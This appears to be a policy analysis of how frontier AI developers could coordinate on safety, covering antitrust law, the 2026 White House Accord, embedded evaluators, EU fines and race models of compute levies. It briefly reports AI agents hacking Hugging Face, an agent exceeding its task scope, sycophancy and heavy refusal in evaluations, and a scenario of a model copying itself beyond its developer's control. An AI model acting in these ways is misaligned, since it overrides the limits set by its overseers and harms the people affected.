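### Which cooperation antitrust law permits

Legal risk is the obstacle to agreement that a government can change most directly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A developer that decides on its own to pause does not break it, because there is no agreement.

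A court usually applies one of two tests to an agreement between rivals. It treats fixing prices, dividing up markets and limiting output as illegal *per se*, without asking whether the particular agreement did harm. It judges most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

Antitrust law can prohibit an agreement among competitors even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

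The table applies these rules to AI safety, drawing on *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a guide for companies.

| What the developers do together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defences | Low |
| Share test methods, or design tests together | Low |
| Give each other access to unreleased models | Higher, because it can reveal plans and release dates |
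| Set technical standards | Depends on how far they restrict products |
| Agree to pause, cap capabilities or delay releases | High, possibly illegal *per se* |
| Pause because a law requires it | None |

Pauses are difficult to agree on, and small changes in their design matter. A 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others also stop work on similar models. They could stop voluntarily under public pressure, by contract, through a shared auditor, or because the law requires it.

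*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* rates the contract as a considerable antitrust risk. The shared auditor is only somewhat safer. Each developer signs separately with the auditor, but each promises to pause if any developer's model fails, so one company's failed test still stops another company's work. Independent, objective tests would at least give the developers an argument for judging the arrangement under the rule of reason.

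A safety standard can avoid much of this problem by judging each developer only on its own results. A rule such as "Do not release a model that fails this test" still restricts output, but it allows a rival whose model passed to release it.

### What the research act offers

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 limits the antitrust risk of some joint work between competitors. It covers research, testing and the exchange of research information, so developers could probably use it to design safety tests together. Courts must judge covered work by the rule of reason. Partners that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual triple damages. If these partners win a case, they may recover their legal fees.

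The act's main protection applies to people making or carrying out a contract, so it may not cover informal cooperation. The act also does not cover agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, which probably excludes a joint pause. It does protect organisations that develop standards, but not the companies taking part. These organisations must have an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, so a private meeting of six developers might not qualify.

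*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, calls the protection partial. It also lists legal problems that would remain even if Congress granted a full antitrust exemption, including trade secrets, export controls, directors' duties to shareholders and state AI laws. An exemption would therefore remove only part of the legal costs.

### How much does the legal risk deter?

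Officials have mostly said that developers do not need an antitrust exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies met with suspicion when they asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that big companies would use both to keep out competitors.

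Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit genuine safety work. Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies in talks could cooperate on safety without it.

Officials do not control private lawsuits, though. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Dario Amodei's remark that coordinating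 on pace would need a waiver. The case may fail, but it gives companies a reason to say less in public about what they would agree to, which makes compatible terms harder to find.

These difficulties also affect ordinary research. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes researchers who find a flaw that probably affects rivals' models too. Because the law is unclear, company lawyers won't let them contact their counterparts without a review, and a slow review can discourage busy researchers from asking. Small companies with few lawyers have the most trouble.

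Uncertainty about antitrust law seems to be a bigger obstacle than outright prohibition, at least for tests and incident reports, so clearer guidance should help. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include explicit protection for AI safety and security work.

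Restoring the old text would not be enough. Its "safety zones" covered partners with at most 20 percent of a market, or research with at least three independent competitors. The leading developers acting together would probably meet neither condition.

Developers can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department would respond to a specific plan. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) considers requesting a letter more burdensome than relying on general guidance. Still, a letter approving a test protocol would help every later group that copied the protocol. Neither a letter nor guidance binds private plaintiffs, although a court may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive.

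Congress could go further with an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from July, contains one and defines threats such as the theft of a model's internal parameters. A 2015 law already exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Such an exemption would make warnings easier to share but would not authorise a joint pause.

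### The standards meetings under the White House Accord

The companies that signed the Accord agreed to meet and set safety standards. Antitrust lawyers usually supervise this kind of contact closely. The law firm Baker Botts reports the commitment in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) but does not assess its antitrust risk.

The closest source to a legal opinion is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). In November the Chamber, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about rivals that coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would be useful. One expert thought a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

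By that reasoning, meetings that produce common methods for audits and internal controls should be fairly safe legally, but discussing release dates at those meetings would not be. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates for putting controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The officials' presence probably does not change the legal position, because the Accord is voluntary and the legally safe kind of pause is one that the law requires.

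### What developers have already shared

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March of that year it announced an agreement among them to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The agreement gives members a permanent channel, so they do not have to negotiate a new arrangement for every warning.

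*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* found very few public details of how the channel works, so outsiders cannot tell how often members use it or whether a warning from one company has changed what another did. The Forum is a plausible place to negotiate a standard, but xAI, now SpaceXAI, was not on the 2025 membership list, and sharing information does not oblige anyone to adopt a safeguard.

In a joint evaluation in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. All the models except o3 were sometimes too eager to agree with users.

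OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models resisted attempts to override their instructions well but were weaker against some other attacks. In tests of factual accuracy, the models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, which reduced errors but made them less useful.

The exercise shows that rivals can test each other's models and publish unflattering results. But it avoided most of the difficulties of setting a shared standard. The models were already public, so neither company had to reveal an unreleased one. Each company used its own tests, so they did not need to agree on a common method or a passing score, and neither promised to act on the results. Felstead suggests that the companies may have kept to public models because they feared regulators, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the choice equally well.

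### A matchmaker that charges for speed

*Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race*, an unreviewed online draft, proposes a body that would both lower these costs and raise money for safety. "Pigovian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued for taxing an activity according to the harm it does to others.

The matchmaker pairs developers that could gain by sharing compute, data or technical discoveries. It finds what each can offer the other, drafts the terms, handles the legal work without exposing either side's secrets before they sign, and checks that both comply. Because this cooperation also speeds up AI development, the matchmaker charges a fee on each deal equal to the expected harm from the speed-up. It spends the fee on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

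The draft builds on a 2025 model by Tan in which each developer decides when to deploy. Developers who fear being beaten can end up deploying even when the expected result, counting the danger, is negative. Tan calls the range of project values where this happens the "suicide region". Better safety knowledge shrinks the region by making deployment less dangerous, and enough knowledge eliminates it.

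The scheme works only under three conditions. Developers must do better by using the matchmaker than by dealing directly with each other or making no deal. The fee must match the harm from faster development. The research that the fee funds must improve safety without advancing capability much.

A deal might be worth $300 million to each of two developers but cost each $400 million to arrange directly. If a matchmaker charges a total of $200 million, split equally, and leaves each with $20 million of other costs, each gains $180 million. For their next deal, the pair could bypass the matchmaker to avoid the fee. To deter this, the draft proposes excluding developers who do so from all future deals, which is a serious threat when there are so few potential partners.

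However, the first two conditions can conflict. If the speed-up is expected to do $1 billion of harm, the fee exceeds the $600 million that the two developers gain together, so they refuse the deal. Refusing is the right outcome, but it brings in no money. The draft assumes that the gains from cooperation far exceed any reasonable fee, and cites *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* as an empirical estimate of what direct deals cost, but that paper is a legal analysis and does not measure the cost.

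#### Why doubling the deals does not halve the wait

More deals bring in more fees, but with diminishing effect. Suppose safety knowledge starts out growing at a rate λ, and the fees raise that rate by *k* every year. The time *T* needed to accumulate the required knowledge *S* then satisfies

λ*T* + ½*kT*² = *S*.

If λ is close to zero, *T* is about √(2*S*/*k*). The matchmaker's flow of deals sets *k*, so the time falls only with the square root of that flow. If the suicide region would take ten years to close, doubling the flow cuts that to about seven years, and quadrupling it cuts it to five. A developer may deploy before the region closes, so the matchmaker has to start well before AI becomes very capable.

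#### When safety research also raises capability

Work on understanding or controlling a model can also make it more useful. The draft measures this leakage by how closely the funded work tracks models' general performance across many benchmarks. In its simpler calculation, if leakage exceeds a critical level, safety cannot catch up in time, no matter how many deals are made.

In a stricter calculation, where safety knowledge accumulates year by year, even a little leakage eventually makes growth harmful. Quadrupling the number of deals halves the time needed for safety. But once leakage accounts for most capability progress, quadrupling the deals also cuts the time before a developer deploys by about three quarters, so a large fund spent on the wrong research is worse than no fund.

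The draft's remedy is to fund only projects whose measured link to capability is below a set limit. The draft acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on how to apply this test to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so the most important safeguard depends on a measurement still in dispute.

#### Using the idea for a safety standard

The matchmaker is paid for deals that make developers faster, so it would earn nothing from a safety standard, which usually makes them slower. A body that negotiated only standards would need another income, such as membership dues or a compute levy. A private body also could not grant immunity from antitrust law, and swapping technical discoveries between the largest developers would probably attract more scrutiny than sharing tests.

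The intermediary would still be useful without the fee. Each developer could confidentially tell the intermediary the strictest version of each test it would accept, and the intermediary would disclose only the strictest version acceptable to all. Developers might understate what they could accept, so the intermediary would also need to see the cost figures behind their answers.

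## Judging what voluntary agreements have achieved

An intermediary can help developers agree on a standard, but the agreement is worth little if they then ignore it. Frontier developers have made several safety pledges in recent years, and four questions help to judge each one:

- Is the duty so specific that two people with the same facts would agree on whether a company had met it?
- Can outsiders see a breach?
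- Does a breach cost the company anything?
- Does the duty still bind a company when a rival ignores it?

A pledge can be specific but hard to verify. In 2023 OpenAI promised to give safety research 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, but outsiders could not check this without seeing how the company used its chips.

The chance of discovery and the cost of a breach work together. In the four-developer example, a developer for which the standard does not pay for itself gains $100 million a year by leaving. Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers the breach and *F* what discovery costs the developer. The developer then has a reason to stay only if

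*p* × *F* > $100 million.

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by breaking a voluntary agreement, and outsiders would discover one breach in four. To deter the developer, a discovered breach has to cost it more than $400 million. That cost could be a fine or a loss of customers, but no cost is large enough if nobody can discover the breach.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories include all five large developers in Epoch AI's compute estimates, but no Chinese developer.

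*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

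The Accord is fairly specific about who checks a company's controls but does not say what the controls must achieve. It contains no test that a model must pass. The auditor judges whether the controls operate as intended, so a company with weak controls could still get a clean report. The public might not learn of a bad report, because none of the four layers requires the company to publish it.

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the document has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". A breach carries no formal penalty, and the document does not say what the other signatories should do if one of them stops complying.

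The Center for AI Safety concludes in *AISN #83* that the four commitments add little to what frontier developers had already promised. It thinks the companies' agreement to meet regularly and set standards could matter more, if it eases their worries about antitrust law. None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI, and Gan found that the Accord would not slow the race.

The Accord became more precise on 3 December, when officials met the companies again. According to CNA, each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls that monitor its models' alignment. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

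These dates make it possible to check part of the Accord, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. The Accord is still not a common standard, because the minimum standards are internal and each of the six companies could write different ones. CNA mentions no penalty for missing a date.

The government will soon have a chance to put some pressure on companies that miss their deadlines. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a federal task force, announced on 4 October, that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, a day after the last deadline. Naming any such companies in the report would slightly damage their reputations.

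### From promising to stop to promising to check

Developers had promised more two years earlier. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents, including China's Zhipu AI, said they would publish how they measured the risks of their frontier models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that they also committed, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, but the Accord contains no such promise.

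Most of the large developers published safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before the Seoul summit, so their policies were not a result of it. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI followed in February 2025, around the deadline the signatories had set, though xAI's policy was still a draft. The summit pledge may well have prompted these later policies. Publishing a policy takes little effort, and anyone can see which companies have not done it.

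The promise to stop is harder to enforce. Each company sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk, so outsiders can rarely show that it should have stopped. Companies can also change the promise. Anthropic, another Seoul signatory, had said it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

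There is a reasonable argument for this change. A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals and, in Gan's model, does fairly little to reduce the risk. If Anthropic would not have paused alone, it is better that other companies and governments know.

But the new condition excuses Anthropic when the race is close, which is when the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model cuts safety.

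A pledge that depended only on a company's own lead would also be useless for a joint pause. If three developers were equally advanced, none would have a lead, so the pledge would not require any of them to pause, even if all three were willing to stop together. A promise to pause if rivals do would work better, since each company could then oblige the others to pause by committing to pause itself.

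Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes another escape clause, which lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. Mengesha likes that the clause is public and states its condition in advance, but points out that it relaxes a commitment without reducing any harm. If every developer had such a clause, one careless company could release all the others from their commitments.

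Companies sometimes hold back a model without any agreement to do so. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also reports that OpenAI will not release its next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. This is real restraint by a leading developer, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons for it, since customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what companies would do when restraint costs them more.

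### When one developer matches another

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same that day. Anthropic announced its first team with such access 33 days later, and OpenAI announced its programme after 65 days.

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators quite different terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives more detail on what they may see and publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms vary, so the table gives Apollo's where OpenAI has no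 single rule. Apollo is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Broadly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Depends on the project; can include unreleased models, source code and training data |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may speak to; assessors can ask for others |
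| What the company may withhold | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and some details of model architecture | From Apollo, anything that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or protected intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto; METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive | Public reports, after a period for responsible disclosure |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thinks OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of treating assessors like employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because they show assessors what they have missed.

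Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI decides in advance which models, documents and researchers Transluce can see. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had made the same point about standards in September. Without standards, it is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because "employee-like access" could mean many things. A shared standard could begin with a list of the systems, messages and staff that every evaluator must be able to reach.

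*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is retreating to the Accord's weaker promise, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something better. If he is right, a loose common agreement can do some harm by giving a company an easier target than the one it had set itself.

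Anthropic's example may have led OpenAI to make its pledge, as one would expect in an assurance game. But OpenAI was also under pressure over its models' attack on Hugging Face, so the pledge is not clear evidence of Anthropic's influence. Matching a public promise is also much easier than providing the same access.

Outsiders can miss a breach even when they have access. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators described the agents' judgment as significantly worse than human researchers'.

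Evaluators may also depend on the company they evaluate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for evaluators, including that they own no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. One of Anthropic's evaluators is Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses deploy AI. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity, which gives Accenture a strong reason to preserve the relationship. Anthropic accepts that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

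Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that both AI companies chose their evaluators and negotiated what those evaluators could see, which a bank does not do with its examiners.

### What legal force adds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to meet the Act's requirements.

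Under the Act, the European Commission can also fine these developers for a breach, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an imaginary company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion. If the chance of receiving that fine were above about one in twelve, the expected fine would exceed the $100 million gain from leaving the standard in the four-developer example. With a smaller fine, the chance would have to be higher.

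Illinois SB 315 makes audits compulsory, while the Accord relies on each company to hire an auditor. The difference matters most when a company is falling behind or no longer fears bad publicity. Such a company could quietly drop a voluntary auditor, but the law would still require audits of it and of its competitors covered by the law.

A legislature that makes safety duties binding still has to define adequate controls, because otherwise a compulsory auditor has the same difficulty as a voluntary one. It also has to require someone to publish the findings, or the audit will not inform the public.

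A company can also face legal consequences without breaking any safety pledge. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A successful suit could make carelessness expensive. But it would come after the harm, and a court would have to work out what the company should have done. A clear standard would set that out beforehand.

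### Planning for failure at another company

Pledges and company policies mostly concern how a developer prevents harm from its own models. Mengesha argues that they leave a gap when prevention fails and several organisations have to respond together. If a model copied itself outside its developer's control but could not improve itself further, existing policies do not make clear whether cloud companies should shut down accounts or whether rival developers should check their own systems. These organisations might discuss such questions for the first time during the emergency.

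Free-riding is part of the explanation, but Mengesha adds that companies also gain from being vague. A precise commitment reduces managers' freedom and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors. It is also easy to get wrong, because a trigger that goes off too often loses credibility and one that goes off too late lets harm accumulate.

Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they do not know how much is needed or what the consequences will be, contributions collapse, even among players who would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to give too little. AI developers that disagree about which capabilities are dangerous could fail to act together for the same reason.

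His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for each one. A plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two companies each expecting the other to act.

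Companies would date their filings and use a standard form, so the authority could later check whether they had done what they said. They might also post a bond, a sum of money that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. Companies that filed good plans might receive lighter regulation or access to publicly funded compute.

Mengesha suggests that transparency could improve coordination considerably even without legal commitments. That seems plausible for companies that already want to cooperate, because they would know what to expect from one another. But his precedents include international health rules that require countries to report outbreaks within a fixed time. A company that benefits from being vague has little reason to file a precise plan voluntarily. The registry is also only a proposal, so nobody yet knows whether companies would file candid plans.

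### Flexible enough to survive, or to abandon?

The best argument for voluntary standards is that AI changes faster than legislation. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that lawmakers often use a technical threshold to decide which models to regulate. Developers then introduced "reasoning" models, which improve through extensive further training after the initial stage. Many of the thresholds did not cover these models, although they were clearly at the frontier. Companies can also update a model almost every week, so even the idea of a single model to regulate may become outdated.

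Developers also have expertise that a legislature lacks, and they can act quickly when they want to. The Accord's signatories went from a general statement to specific deadlines in about nine weeks. If OpenAI learns from its first assessments that evaluators need different access, it can change the terms without waiting for a new law.

But a company can use the same flexibility to weaken a promise. Anthropic could make its pause conditional without anyone's permission, and OpenAI could decide for itself what "employee-like" meant. Each company kept the less burdensome part of a commitment and limited a part that could slow it down or expose its secrets. Two cases do not prove a general rule, but they fit what the models of a race predict.

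Public pressure can discourage such retreats. Eastland describes a series of hacks by OpenAI's agents, warnings from former employees of AI companies, and a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who wanted stricter AI rules. The Accord came five weeks before the November elections. In a quieter year, a company would have less to fear from breaking its word and dropping its auditor.

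Ball proposes a compromise in which developers could join voluntarily but would lose valuable legal protection if they left. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Several certifiers would compete, which could encourage better methods but might also lead developers to look for the most lenient one. Ball's safeguards against this include government oversight of the certifiers.

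In the four-developer example, this protection would keep the reluctant developer in the standard if it were worth more than $100 million a year and ended when the developer left. The public would bear some of the cost. Someone harmed by a criminal's misuse of a model might have nobody else to sue who could pay damages, and the developer would have less financial reason to prevent misuse beyond what the certifier required.

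## Predicting how developers respond when compute costs more

A compute levy raises the cost of chips for every developer, including those that refuse to sign any voluntary agreement. This could make AI safer by slowing development, but it also makes safety research more expensive, because that research runs on the same chips as capability research. Economic models suggest that the net effect can be either more safety or less.

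### Why a uniform levy does not favour safety

Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2, and a 10 percent levy raises the price to $2.20. A developer that gives up one hour of capability research still gets one hour of safety research in exchange. Because the levy doesn't change the relative price of the two, it gives the developer a reason to use fewer chips overall but no direct reason to move chips from one to the other.

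A uniform compute levy raises a project's costs by a smaller percentage when more of its budget goes to salaries. If a capability project spends 80 percent of its budget on compute and a safety project spends 40 percent, a 10 percent levy would raise their costs by 8 and 4 percent respectively, slightly favouring safety research. If safety research needs more compute per researcher than capability research, the levy would slightly favour capability research instead.

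### A race in which compute buys both

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ignore salaries and treat compute as the only input. In their model, each developer buys compute at a price *r* per unit and divides it between safety (*X*ₛ) and performance (*X*ₚ). Performance, *p*, is

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β,

where ^ means "to the power of". *B* measures how productive the developer is, and β how quickly performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double performance.

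Safety, *s*, depends on performance as well as on safety compute:

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(–θ).

*A* and α play the same roles here as *B* and β. The new parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer adds safety compute. If θ is negative, systems that perform better are also safer. Jensen and colleagues suggest that this could happen where customers buy only safe products, as with self-driving cars.

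The number *s* is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so the chance that it does not is *s*/(1 + *s*). For example, *s* = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins the race, so the chance σ that none does is the product of these individual chances.

A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of the total performance of all developers. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer also loses *d*. A developer's expected payoff is therefore

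σ*q* – (1 – σ)*d* – *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ).

Each developer chooses the two amounts of compute that maximise this payoff, given what its rivals choose. When developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

θ > α/β.

To see why, suppose developers multiply both kinds of compute by the same number *c*. Safety then changes by a factor of *c*^(α – θβ). If θβ is larger than α, the exponent is negative, so cutting both kinds of compute raises safety. The developer has less compute to make its system safe, but the system is also weaker, and the second effect is larger. (The paper's introduction words the condition the other way round, but the equations support the version given here.)

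Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model exactly, so they calculated the developers' choices at many combinations of values and found that the condition held. This is strong evidence about the model but not a proof. The condition also held in a version where only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

### The same levy with opposite effects

Jensen and colleagues plot an example with two developers in which α and β are both 0.5, so more expensive compute raises safety when θ is above 1 and lowers it when θ is below 1. The calculation below uses the same α and β, but its other numbers are invented. If a disaster happens, each developer loses the prize and also suffers damage equal to half the prize's value. Each developer starts with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, so there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of them does. A very large levy then doubles the price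 of compute.

| Effect of doubling the price | Steep trade-off (θ = 2) | Mild trade-off (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for safety | –53% | –46% |
| Compute used for performance | –36% | –53% |
| Safety's share of compute | 67% → 60% | 33% → 36% |
| Chance of disaster | 19.0% → 17.8% | 19.0% → 21.0% |

When the trade-off is steep, halving both kinds of compute would improve each developer's odds of avoiding disaster from 9:1 to about 12.7:1. But with disaster less likely, extra performance puts less at risk, so the developers cut performance compute by only 36 percent, which undoes most of the improvement and leaves the odds at 9.7:1. Developers in Gan's model similarly speed up when they have to do more safety research.

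When the trade-off is mild, halving both kinds of compute would worsen the odds to about 7.6 to 1. The developers limit the decline by partly protecting safety research, and the odds end at 8 to 1.

The mix of work therefore changes even though the relative price does not. Safety research's share of compute falls in the example where AI becomes safer and rises in the one where AI becomes more dangerous, so a government that judged its levy by that share would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases.

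The effects are also small for such an enormous levy. A 1 percent levy would change the chance of disaster by less than 0.03 percentage points in either example. The size of the effect depends on the values chosen, but a low-rate levy meant to raise money probably has little effect on safety through the price of compute alone. Its benefit has to come from how the government spends the money or what it requires in return.

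### When developers are unequal

A government could also charge developers different prices for compute, for example by taxing all of them and giving some a discount. Jensen and colleagues find that a big enough discount for a single developer can bring the risk of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. Its rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety instead of performance. This result assumes that developers value performance only for beating rivals. A developer that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake, or for the revenue, would keep improving performance after the others had given up.

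Smaller discounts are less reliable. In one example, one developer is twice as productive as the other at turning compute into performance, and the government can halve the price for either or both.

- If safety becomes moderately harder as performance improves, the best choice is to help only the more productive developer. Its lead grows, and with less pressure from behind it can afford more safety.
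- If safety becomes much harder, helping nobody is best.
- If performance barely affects safety, the answer depends on who can cause a disaster. When either developer can, a discount for the leader is worse than one for the laggard, because it widens the gap and the laggard cuts corners to keep up.

Taxes often exempt smaller companies. In a race between unequal developers, such an exemption works like a discount for those behind. If the safety trade-off is steep, the exemption brings them closer to the leader and may push both them and the leader to take more risks. There may still be good reasons to exempt small companies, but a levy's designer should not assume the exemption is harmless.

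Discounts for the more careful developer can backfire too. If the developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, helping the careful one is better only when the disagreement is large and only the winner, rather than either developer, can cause a disaster. If they differ in how much a disaster would harm them, it is often better to help the one with less to lose. A discount for the careful developer leads the other to put less effort into safety so it can catch up, and the careful one may not be able to offset the added risk.

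*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper by one of its authors, concludes that simply changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, much like a levy credit, would probably be much better. The paper does not model conditional discounts, so the preference for them is a judgment about what to study next.

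### When the number of developers matters more

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a different answer from a similar starting point. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because the firms put more of those resources into speed. Gan also finds that additional competitors usually add risk, as do Armstrong and colleagues. A levy that drove weaker developers out of the market could therefore improve safety. Jensen and colleagues' model cannot capture this effect because its developers never leave the race.

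Cutting each firm's resources always delays AGI, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it they expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway.

A firm may race to build AGI even if it expects to lose money by winning, because it expects to lose more if a rival wins. Suppose AGI would earn the winner $100 billion if it is safe and cost every firm $150 billion if it is not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The winner expects to lose $25 billion. But if a rival will build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose $75 billion. Entering with an even chance of winning cuts that expected loss to $50 billion, assuming its entry doesn't change the risk.

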